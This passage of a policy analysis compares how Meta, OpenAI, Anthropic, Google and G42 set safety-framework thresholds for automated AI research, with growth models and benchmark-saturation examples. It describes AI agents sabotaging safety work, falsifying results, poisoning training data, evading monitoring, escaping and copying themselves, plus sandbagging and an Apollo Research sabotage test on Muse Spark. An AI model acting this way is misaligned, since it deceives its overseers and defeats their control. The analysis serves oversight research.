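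Whether self-improvement meets OpenAI's requirement of measurability is also debatable. When it announced the criteria, OpenAI described its tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company never defined the "generational improvement" in its upper threshold or explained how to compare one release with another. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5. If these complaints are right, OpenAI included research automation partly because it applied its own criterion loosely. Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that such criteria restrict a framework to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure, an objection that applies at least as much to Meta.

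The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows how widely developers share this approach. The Forum is an industry association, and its members with frameworks in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identified four features of the risks that belong in a framework:

- The model adds to the danger compared with existing tools.
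- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible pathway to it.
- It could be immediate or irreversible.

These are close to Meta's four criteria, except that the Forum asks for a credible pathway and doesn't require a simulation. It notes that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, but warns developers against becoming too speculative.

The Forum then lists three areas where it sees an emerging consensus: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third includes AI systems that improve themselves rapidly by automating all of AI research, though the Forum acknowledges that this risk is entirely novel and that nobody has an established way to assess it. Five of the six members treated research automation as a risk in their frameworks. Meta, the sixth, mentioned it only as something that could make its other risks worse.

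Meta may have left out research automation more because of where its analysis started than because of its criteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute, or start with an ability and ask where it might lead, and good threat modelling usually does both. Meta's published method started with catastrophes, which makes research automation easy to overlook because it could contribute to many of them without being the obvious cause of any. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 includes research automation under almost the same four criteria, so the criteria alone cannot have forced Meta to leave it out.

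### The pathway step by step

The proposed pathway from research automation to catastrophe has five steps:

1. AI agents take over most of the research and engineering inside a company.
2. AI progress speeds up, and the staff understand less of how their newest models came about.
3. Testing, safeguards and government oversight do not speed up by the same amount.
4. Models gain dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them, or such models spread to people outside the company.
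5. Somebody uses those abilities to cause a catastrophe, or a model with aims of its own does so.

Clymer and colleagues developed a fuller version after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. In its first step, agents automate most of a laboratory's research, which they define as the point where giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

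Some of the dangers come from the automation itself. An agent with aims its developers did not intend could try to hide them by sabotaging safety work. For example, it could falsify experimental results, put dangerous material into training data, or fail to report bad behaviour by a model it was asked to check. It could also use the company's computers for unauthorised work, such as finding ways around the systems that monitor it. A rogue employee could misuse the agents in similar ways.

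Faster research creates other dangers. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every year and needs six months to test each one and build safeguards for it. If research becomes five times as fast, a new generation arrives about every ten weeks, and the company will have trained two more generations before it finishes testing and safeguarding the first. Governments could fall further behind, because when Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally.

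Faster research would also make theft more serious. Today, someone who steals a model gets a product that slowly becomes outdated. If the model could do AI research, the thief could use it to build better ones without hiring experts. A model that escaped by itself could do the same. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of capable models could also strengthen defences and make power less concentrated, but they recommend caution until society can withstand the attacks such models would make possible.

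### When progress feeds on itself

The most dramatic version of the pathway depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could happen through software alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But good ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress slows down, whereas if it takes only three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. Progress speeds up when the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

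Economists summarise this with a number, r. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles r times. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is above 1, the factor is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling is slower. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

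| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 930 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 300 days |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 120 days |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | About 85 days |

Taken literally, any value of r above 1 leads to infinite progress in a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. That can't happen, because r would fall as software approached its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

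The table also shows that rapid change does not require runaway feedback. At r = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Forethought very roughly compares this gain with the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which also benefited from more and better chips. Here, though, the improvement would start from systems that could already do all of the research.

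Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. For image recognition, Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4. It lowers this to 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing, because researchers made the past gains while their computing power was increasing rapidly.

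### Whether computing power stops the feedback

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting to run experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) shows how much the debate depends on whether this objection is right.

They first estimated r from the number of published papers, and got central values above 1 for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, all with wide uncertainty. They then tried a second method based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, they put yearly growth at 1.3 for spending on computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds in research. If staff account for the other third, this gives

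r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is very close to the dividing line.

This figure still applies to a company whose computing power is growing. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline model, research input is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power and L is research labour. If K stays fixed, doubling L raises research input by only 26%. Runaway progress would then require r to be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are lower. Under the stricter assumption that research cannot keep growing without more of both inputs, a fixed supply of chips eventually stops the feedback, whatever the value of r.

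The baseline model still allows a burst of rapid progress. At r = 0.96, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. If the first took a month, software would be eight times as efficient after just over five months. The difficult part would be getting the first doubling down to a month. Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months. Speeding that up sixfold with the same chips would take 6³ = 216 times as much research labour. Forethought expects automation to supply more than that, since a company that can train a leading model will soon have enough chips to run millions of copies of it.

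Forethought also doubts that computing power would be such a strict limit. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can often predict the result of a large experiment from small ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing power.

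Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results support part of this argument. The best model got more out of the same computing time than the human experts did, though only on problems that were quick to score. Davidson doubts that acceleration would last, partly because of a shortage of computing power for experiments, and this counts against the argument.

Training time could be another limit, since the largest models take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay runaway progress more than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time.

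Ho and Whitfill have more basic doubts about all these calculations. Economists designed the underlying model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but it is used here for growth of many orders of magnitude. The model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. It also treats better AI as a larger number of equal researchers, although each one might instead become cleverer. Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover, but admit that the most informative ones might need as much computing power as training a leading model.

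### Which pathways need runaway progress

The dispute over r matters a great deal for some pathways and hardly at all for others.

| Pathway | What it requires | Is runaway progress necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sabotage safety work | Agents with unintended aims, doing research that people no longer check closely | No |
| Agents or a rogue employee misuse the company's computers | Weak monitoring inside the company | No |
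| Testing and oversight fall behind | A large speed-up that lasts for months | No, though it would make the problem much worse |
| A stolen or escaped model improves itself until it is dangerous | Rapid gains with little computing power or human help | Yes, or something close to it |
| AI far beyond human ability arrives within months | Feedback that stays strong through many doublings | Yes |

Meta's requirement for a scenario it could simulate is most reasonable for the last two. Clymer and colleagues call their accounts of rapid self-improvement speculative, accept that it may never happen, and propose no specific measurement that would show it was about to happen.

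The requirement that a pathway can be simulated is much less of an obstacle for sabotage. A tester can give an agent a piece of safety research, tell it to spoil the results covertly, and see whether the reviewers notice. This would not prove that a catastrophe would follow, but Meta did not require such proof for its hacking and biological scenarios either. Meta's definition of a threat scenario was a greater obstacle, because in 2025 an agent that sabotaged the research on its own initiative probably would not have counted as a threat actor, though a rogue employee who misused the company's agents would have.

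## Meta in 2026: adding research automation with a measurable threshold

On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced its framework, published fourteen months earlier, with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It adds loss of control to the two areas Meta already covered. In one of the new threat scenarios, AI development speeds up until new abilities emerge faster than Meta can evaluate them. Meta calls the ability that would make this possible "autonomous AI R&D" and defines it as consistently doing tasks representative of an AI researcher's work without human help.

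Meta also wrote a test for this ability and put numbers in it, so its framework is a good place to examine the argument that nobody can measure research automation well enough to base a decision on the result. Developers have mostly implied this argument. Cohere comes closest to stating it, since it limits itself to risks that are known, measurable or observable today. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because a threshold is supposed to trigger expensive decisions, such as delaying a release. If a company can interpret the result however it likes, the threshold does not restrain it, and may reassure people who had good reason to worry. On this view, having no threshold is more honest.

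### Watching the controls instead of listing the catastrophes

Meta kept its four criteria almost unchanged, including the requirement for a scenario that testers can simulate, but it changed the kind of outcome a scenario can lead to. For weapons and cyberattacks, the outcome is still a harm, such as large-scale casualties, but for loss of control it is the failure of a "control mechanism", one of the ways people direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta currently tracks two of these mechanisms, its ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. It argues that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few mechanisms, while the catastrophes that could result may be impossible to foresee.

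This threshold avoids the main obstacle from 2025 because Meta can check whether its evaluations are keeping up, rather than having to simulate a company losing control of its own research.

Losing the ability to evaluate a model does not hurt anyone by itself, so it is hard to see how it meets the criterion that an outcome be catastrophic. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system ceased to perform as intended, and considers it unrealistic to expect that a system nobody controls would always perform as intended. The second claim is easy to accept, but the first is much stronger. Most malfunctions are not catastrophes, and a company that could not evaluate its newest model could leave it switched off until it had adequate tests. Meta's definition of loss of control supports the first claim a little, because it covers only cases where people cannot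 feasibly regain control of systems that could have a significant effect on the world, but a backlog of unfinished tests falls far short of that.

The assumption makes more sense as a precaution than as a prediction. An airline similarly grounds a plane with a faulty altimeter without first working out how it might crash.

Two smaller changes also made it easier to include research automation. Meta's scenarios no longer need an attacker, because they now include threat actors only where relevant. Meta also used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and now asks whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, which it defines as being a material factor. Research automation would rarely have met the old standard, because faster AI research also depends on chips, staff and other companies' models.

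Meta has not explained why it added the category. It promises to justify each modification in its change log, but the entry for loss of control only records the addition. The changes in Meta's definitions show how research automation came to fit the framework, but it is unclear whether Meta now regards the 2025 omission as a mistake.

### The two stages

A model reaches Meta's first "capability checkpoint" when it autonomously and consistently completes software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work two or more hours. Other checkpoints cover a model's ability to change its behaviour during tests and to pursue a hidden task alongside its assigned one. A model that reaches none of the checkpoints is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no specific safeguards against loss of control.

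Meta designs these early tests to show that a risk is absent, so it makes sense for them to trigger easily. Two hours is now a low threshold, because METR estimates the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. For a leading model, the risk assessment therefore depends almost entirely on the enhanced evaluation that follows.

Meta asks whether a model can, without help, do the kind of research its senior research engineers do to make models more capable, "and/or" whether AI progress has become much faster than in the past as a result. Presumably either would be enough. To judge the rate of progress, Meta looks at how long models take to saturate new benchmarks, which means scoring so high that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. It would count progress as substantially faster if models saturated benchmarks within six months of their release in several areas,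 such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and agentic tasks. In each area, this must hold consistently for at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

If a model seems likely to contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It then decides whether the risk is high or critical.

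An invented example shows how the measure of progress would work. Suppose Meta follows two areas and sees these results:

| Area | Benchmark | Released | Saturated | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | January 10, 2027 | May 20, 2027 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | B | February 1, 2028 | June 15, 2028 | 4.5 |
| Agentic tasks | C | March 1, 2027 | August 15, 2027 | 5.5 |
| Agentic tasks | D | December 1, 2027 | July 20, 2028 | 7.6 |
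| Agentic tasks | E | April 1, 2028 | September 10, 2028 | 5.3 |

Mathematics qualifies on June 15, 2028, because models saturated both benchmarks in under six months and the benchmarks came out less than 18 months apart. Agentic tasks are harder to judge. By September 10, models have saturated two of the three benchmarks within six months. If any two are enough, the results now meet Meta's measure of a substantial acceleration. But if "consistently" allows no exceptions, benchmark D prevents that result, and Meta has to wait until somebody publishes another benchmark and models saturate it.

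Even on the more lenient reading, the warning would come late. If the speed of AI progress doubled at the start of 2027, Meta would find out about 20 months later, after about 40 months of progress at the old rate.

The example also leaves unclear whose models count. Meta writes that "the model" saturates the benchmarks. But a model finished in June 2028 came far too late to saturate benchmark A within six months, so the 18-month period makes sense only if Meta also counts earlier models. Meta does not specify whether other companies' models count too. If they don't, progress could accelerate everywhere else without Meta's measure detecting it, as long as Meta's own models lagged behind.

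### What saturation can and cannot measure

Outsiders can check saturation, which is a large advantage over the measures that the three leading developers use. Benchmarks have public release dates and companies usually publish their scores, whereas only Anthropic knows how productive its researchers are. Saturation also tracks actual progress, which is useful because ability on individual tasks may not translate into progress. Demirer and colleagues found that in software, much more code led to only slightly more releases.

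However, benchmark saturation cannot show what caused the progress. A model may do well on a new benchmark because Meta bought more chips, a rival published a better training method, or the training data contained similar questions. Meta wants to know whether AI systems doing research have sped up progress, but how quickly benchmarks are saturated depends on everything the industry does. Anthropic handles this better by requiring that automation plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster progress.

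If new abilities emerge faster than Meta can evaluate them, as in the scenario it describes, Meta has a problem, and it may not matter much whether those abilities came from automated research or from buying many more chips. Saturation is a poor measure of research automation, but it is a more reasonable warning that evaluation may fall behind.

It is also sensitive to how hard people make their benchmarks. As a rough model, let D be the distance between the best score when a benchmark comes out and the score that counts as saturation, and let v be the speed at which models improve. The time to saturation is then

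T = D ÷ v

If D is 12 points and models gain one point a month, saturation takes 12 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it takes six, and the benchmark counts towards Meta's threshold. But designers want their benchmarks to last, so they may respond to faster progress by making them harder. If they double D to 24 points, saturation takes 12 months again and the measure no longer shows the acceleration. A benchmark with a D of five points would saturate within six months even without any acceleration. Meta could correct for some of this by comparing benchmarks on which the best models started with similar scores.

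The more important omission is that benchmark saturation doesn't measure how long Meta's evaluations take, although the scenario is about new abilities appearing faster than Meta can evaluate them. A more direct measure would compare the time needed to evaluate a model with the time until a substantially better one is ready. If evaluation takes ten weeks and a better model arrives every eight, Meta is falling behind, whether or not the benchmarks are saturated. Meta should be able to collect both figures from its own records. It plans to develop ways of tracking how autonomous research affects the rate of AI progress, so it may eventually adopt a similar measure.

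### Imprecise thresholds and missing ones

The three leading developers have each tried to define the same danger. Their thresholds look like this beside Meta's:

| Developer | Research the model can do | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | Doubles, with automation plausibly a substantial cause |
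| OpenAI, lower threshold | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | No criterion |
| OpenAI, upper threshold | Is a superhuman research agent | A generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |
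| Meta | Can do tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work at Meta | Models saturate new benchmarks within six months |

Meta's criterion for research ability looks easier to reach than Anthropic's or Google's, since a model could probably do the typical tasks of one engineer long before it could replace a whole research staff. Meta's criterion also has no cost condition. On speed, Anthropic and OpenAI specify how much faster progress must become, Meta specifies a deadline for benchmarks, and Google judges for itself what "substantially" means. All of these definitions are imprecise in places. The four companies set different thresholds, but they broadly agree on considering how much of the research a model can do and how fast the field is moving.

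Meta's threshold is imprecise, but Meta was still able to draw one. Without a threshold, no test result obliges a company to do anything. With an imprecise one, people can disagree about the cases in the middle, but the cases at either end are clear. A model that fails almost every two-hour programming task has not reached Meta's checkpoint under any interpretation of "consistently", and a model that runs a research programme for a month without help has passed it. The vagueness becomes a serious problem only when a model is close to the threshold, but that is also when a company has the strongest motive to interpret the threshold in its own favour.

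Meta accepts similar vagueness for biological weapons. One of its scenarios involves small groups acquiring "sufficient scientific capabilities" for complex laboratory work, and Meta calls threat modelling in this area intrinsically difficult. Other developers' 2025 frameworks, whose wording METR has collected, are no more exact. Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and deploy a weapon, while OpenAI looked for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither phrase contains a number, and nobody can run the decisive experiment of letting novices try to build a weapon. A developer that accepts a biological threshold of this kind cannot consistently reject research automation on the grounds that the threshold would be imprecise.

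Meta treats uncertainty more strictly for biology than for research automation. When it tested Muse Spark, the model it introduced in April 2026, it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the unprotected model as high risk. In its enhanced evaluation for loss of control, Meta similarly counts it against a model if it can't rule out that the model can evade monitoring. The criterion for research ability has no such clause, so if Meta can't tell whether a model does the work of a senior research engineer, it may treat the criterion as not met. Meta could add the clause without inventing a better test.

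Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, also attempted a measurement. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested models for seven risks, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", using a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. None of the models crossed the yellow line for AI research. The result is too old to be informative about current models, but it shows that another institution considered the risk measurable enough to rate models on it in the same year that Meta left it out.

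### What Meta found in its own models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, describes how the company applied the framework to Muse Spark. Meta's test for the checkpoint differed from the framework's in two ways. The framework calls for tasks that take a professional at least two hours, but Meta used the hard subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That subset includes tasks that take more than one hour. Meta also set the bar at solving about 50% of them, which most people would not call consistent. Both changes are cautious because they make the checkpoint easier to reach.

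Meta also tested the model on machine learning engineering and complete research projects. In MLE-Bench, a model competes in past machine learning competitions from Kaggle, where the best human entries won medals. AIRS-Bench consists of 20 problems from recent research papers and provides no starting code, so the model has to come up with an approach, run experiments and refine its method. In July, Meta ran a similar but not identical set of tests on an updated model and published the results in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

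| Test | Level Meta considers indicative | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard tasks | About 50% solved | 42.9% | 24 of 42 tasks (57%) solved at least once |
| MLE-Bench, 30 competitions | Medals in 60% | 15.8% | Not among the listed tests |
| AIRS-Bench, 20 research problems | No figure given | Beat the best published human result on 5 | Beat expert results on 7 |

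Muse Spark therefore missed both numerical levels. On MLE-Bench it had 24 hours for each competition but typically submitted its final answer after about four. Meta took this as a sign that the model could not sustain open-ended engineering work on its own. The other models Meta tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also fell short of 60%, although Claude reached 52%. In some cases, Claude and Gemini seemed to be reproducing memorized winning solutions.

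These scores depend a good deal on how the tester sets up the model. Meta measured GPT-5.4 at 18.6% on MLE-Bench, while OpenAI had reported 23.3% for the same model. Meta thinks the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working. A gap of that size would not have changed any rating here, but it could change the rating of a model close to the threshold.

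Muse Spark 1.1 crossed one of the levels in July, solving 24 of the 42 hard software tasks at least once. Counting this way is generous, because a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Such a model would pass easily despite failing four out of five attempts on average. The measure is fine as a first alarm, and it worked as Meta had intended. Meta decided that the result warranted enhanced evaluations, ran them, and concluded that Muse Spark 1.1 still could not reliably carry out key AI research tasks over a sustained period. It kept the rating at moderate or lower.

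This is good evidence that an imprecise threshold can be useful. Without the threshold, Meta would have had no particular reason to examine Muse Spark 1.1 more closely, and outsiders would not know that the model had improved this much in under three months.

The enhanced evaluations are less convincing. In the framework, Meta promises to compare the model's work with that of a senior research engineer at the company, or to measure how quickly benchmarks saturate. In its chapter on AI acceleration, Meta reports neither. It relies mostly on public benchmarks for coding, long tasks and research, and notes that Muse Spark 1.1 trails or roughly matches the best competing models on several of them. This comparison does not show that Muse Spark 1.1 is below the threshold, because the competing models might be above it.

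Meta also argues that reliable automation would require expert-level performance across diverse, open-ended research problems, and Muse Spark 1.1 beat the experts on only 7 of the 20 problems in AIRS-Bench. This standard is demanding because AIRS-Bench compares models with the best published results, which most senior research engineers would not match on most of the problems. If Meta uses this standard instead of the framework's, a model could do much of an engineer's ordinary work before the company rated it as high risk.

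A model might also hide what it can do. Meta checked whether Muse Spark deliberately underperformed on dangerous chemistry and biology tasks, but not on AI research tasks. When asked whether a task was part of an evaluation, the model recognised 66% of the loss-of-control tasks, compared with 33% of the chemical and biological ones. Recognising an evaluation doesn't mean the model underperformed on it, and Meta found little sign of spontaneous underperformance in chemistry and biology. Still, the threshold for research automation depends on ability, so the same check would be useful for research tasks.

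Some of the most relevant results did not count towards the rating. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, told Muse Spark to sabotage another model by fine-tuning it to behave maliciously. Muse Spark completed several short tasks of this kind in an isolated, unmonitored environment. This is close to the simulated sabotage scenario that Meta could have used to satisfy its own criteria in 2025. Meta published the finding but considered the method not robust enough to inform its risk assessment directly.

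The later models got the same overall rating. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several agents work on a problem together, and Meta left its risk thresholds unchanged. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta assessed the remaining risk with protections in place as moderate or lower, including for loss of control, and promised a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon". The comparison with rivals will be harder to use for these models, because *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on key benchmarks for agents and coding. It also says that Meta trained both models on long-running tasks.

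### What happens when a model crosses the line

A threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences, and the revision that added research automation also changed Meta's response at every risk level. According to the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" for critical risk, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high risk.

The change is smaller than it looks from the labels. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The 2026 framework still allows development to continue only once Meta has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but the presumption has shifted from stopping to continuing. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, assign the rating. Since Meta also lowered the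 required contribution from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", models should now reach the threshold sooner and face a milder response.

The response at the critical level is especially important for research automation because most of the danger arises before release. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens can make a public chatbot safer, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a model that Meta's own researchers use to build the next one. Meta recognises that loss of control could occur with any kind of deployment, including purely internal use. It plans to assess the risk from internal use regularly and give the authorities summaries where appropriate.

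Meta has not described a safeguard that fits the problem. Its near-term plans for loss of control are to improve detection and monitoring, prepare safety cases in advance, and track how autonomous research affects the pace of progress. These would help Meta notice that its evaluations were falling behind, but would not help the evaluations catch up. To close the gap, Meta would need to test faster or build more slowly, for example by limiting research agents' computing power or by refusing to train a successor until it had finished evaluating the current model. Meta may have such measures in mind, but the framework does not commit it to any of them.

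Meta still leaves several other risks outside its main categories because it considers the existing evaluations too nascent. These risks include nuclear and radiological weapons, for which Meta sees access to materials as the main obstacle, and AI systems that control drones, robots or infrastructure. Meta has sketched a test for the second risk but still doesn't consider it ready to include. The idea is that if a model can't fly a simulated drone to a particular piece of furniture in a house, it probably can't direct a swarm of real ones.

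Meta also calls its threat modelling for loss of control "nascent", yet it included two parts of that category and left out two others. One omitted part is loss of containment, as when a model copies itself to another computer. The other is the gradual loss of people's ability to understand and overrule AI decisions as they hand over more work and lose the skills to check it. Automating AI research could cause both, and the second could begin well before progress became fast enough to saturate a benchmark in six months.

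## G42: leaving autonomous AI to a later version

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi that develops language models, including Jais, which specialises in Arabic. It published its safety framework on February 6, 2025, three days after Meta, and set thresholds only for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. In its online summary, G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions", which suggests that it thought a threshold for autonomous AI might be worthwhile but premature.

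A company that calls a threshold premature can accept that the risk is real and that someone will eventually measure it, while arguing that its own models are still far from the threshold. That will not stay true forever, so the strength of the argument depends on the company's plan for noticing when its models get close.

### What G42 postponed

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, quotes at length from G42's full framework in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. G42 first did its own risk analysis and identified potentially hazardous capabilities in several areas, including biology, cybersecurity and "autonomous operations in specialized fields". With help from METR and SaferAI, it then narrowed the list, giving priority to capabilities that could have a large impact and were feasible to measure and monitor. G42 kept biology and cybersecurity and said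 it might later add the two areas it left out, including autonomous operations.

This is a general rule for choosing risks, and G42 does not explain how it applied the rule to autonomous operation. It may have judged the impact too small or the measurement too difficult. SaferAI made a similar criticism and gave G42 25% for justifying its exclusions, though the only other companies to score above 10% were Anthropic and OpenAI.

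G42 defines autonomous operation as an AI system's ability to make unsupervised decisions with critical implications, particularly in sectors such as healthcare or defence. A broad reading of this could include an agent that decides by itself how to train the next model. But the examples suggest that G42 had in mind systems that can kill someone with one bad decision. Much of the danger in research automation comes from speed, and a threshold for unsupervised decisions would miss research that sped up a great deal while a person still approved every important decision.

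G42 postponed addressing a related risk, autonomous AI, and gave no reason for omitting research automation. It may well have thought it premature to address research automation too, but that is an inference.

### What would end the wait

G42 planned to introduce its framework in three phases. It would set up governance, basic security and capability definitions in the first six months, and expand its safeguards and adversarial testing in the next six. Cabral reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that the third phase would be "continuous improvement and expansion". This phase should have begun in February 2026. In May, G42 was still offering the same framework for download, and no later version seems to have appeared since.

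At the launch, G42 (2025) said that its thresholds also covered "autonomous decision-making risks", and G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) repeated this in October. The framework contains no such threshold, only a statement that G42 may add one. The most likely explanation is loose wording, but someone who read only the announcements would think that G42 had already added one.

G42 uses its scheduled internal reviews and annual third-party reviews to decide whether to add risks to its framework. It expects to consider near misses at G42 or elsewhere, recommendations from outside experts it trusts, and changes in industry standards. These are sensible, but none of them obliges G42 to act. They also don't include measurements of a model, so G42's models could become much better at AI research without affecting any of them.

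Waiting for industry standards also works only if other companies act first. Some have, and seven of the twelve frameworks now mention research automation, so by its own criteria G42 has a reason to reconsider waiting.

SaferAI wanted G42 to state more precise conditions for adding a risk. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework, and it ranked the framework third of the twelve overall, so this was not hostile criticism. G42 scored 90% both for its management risk committee and for its use of external auditors, the highest scores any developer received on those criteria. G42 therefore has people who could add a risk, but it has not told them when they must do so.

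### The case for waiting

Thorough tests are expensive. G42's most ambitious test for biological threats would have volunteers do safe laboratory experiments with and without a language model. A similar study of AI research would need skilled engineers and a lot of computing time. A single attempt by a human expert in TasteVal cost over $9,000. The company would learn almost nothing from such a study if the model cannot write a working training script.

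Early thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic has replaced its 2025 threshold, and Meta's two-hour checkpoint is already low for leading models. A company that waits can copy the thresholds that other developers keep.

The best argument for leaving autonomous AI to a later version is that a company behind the leaders gets advance warning. If G42 is a year behind, today's leading models show roughly what its own will be able to do next year, and other companies have already tested them. G42 would lose little by waiting, as long as somebody there was tracking what the leading models could do.

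However, a company can catch up suddenly. G42 could build its next model on a newly released open one and gain a year's progress at once. It could also automate its research with a model it had bought, even if its own models were weak. G42 already asks suppliers of outside AI systems more than forty questions, on subjects such as legal compliance, training data and bias. It could also ask itself whether it plans to use the system for AI research.

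### How much can change between reviews

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow over T months by a factor of

2^(T/3.6)

which is about 10 for a year.

Suppose a company wants its safeguards ready before a model's time horizon reaches 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. At its annual review, its best model has a time horizon of 20 hours. That is an eighth of the threshold, but only three doublings away from it. Three doublings take 10.8 months, so the company's best model will cross the threshold before the next review.

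The company also needs time to build tests and safeguards. If it does nothing at this review, it will start at the next one, T months later, and finish after a further L months of preparation. It can safely wait only if the model's time horizon is now below

160 ÷ 2^((T+L)/3.6) hours

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Can wait below, if no preparation is needed | Can wait below, if preparation takes six months |
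|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 50 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 90 hours | 28 hours |

With annual reviews and six months of preparation, the company has to start when its model has reached only a thirty-second of the threshold.

A company that is behind the best public models can postpone the subject, but only for a while. With those models at 27 hours, a company exactly a year behind would be at about 2.7 hours and, at the same rate of growth, would reach the 160-hour threshold in 21 months. It could safely do nothing at this year's review. At next year's, its model would be at 27 hours and nine months from the threshold, which leaves enough time for six months of preparation. If the company postponed the subject again, its model would reach the threshold before the following review.

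The threshold of 160 hours is invented, and G42's models may not improve as fast as the leading ones. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would grow only 3.3-fold in a year, and an annual review would be about as safe as a six-monthly one is in the table. Errors in the time horizons matter less. Even the 2.3-fold error ErnestScribbler considered possible would move the crossing date by only about four months.

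Meta also promises to review its framework only "at least annually". This matters less for research automation at Meta, because the framework already has a threshold that Meta can apply to a new model at any time. G42 would first have to add the risk to its framework through a review.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. It keeps the cost of testing low without leaving research automation out. A company that adopted it would proceed as follows:

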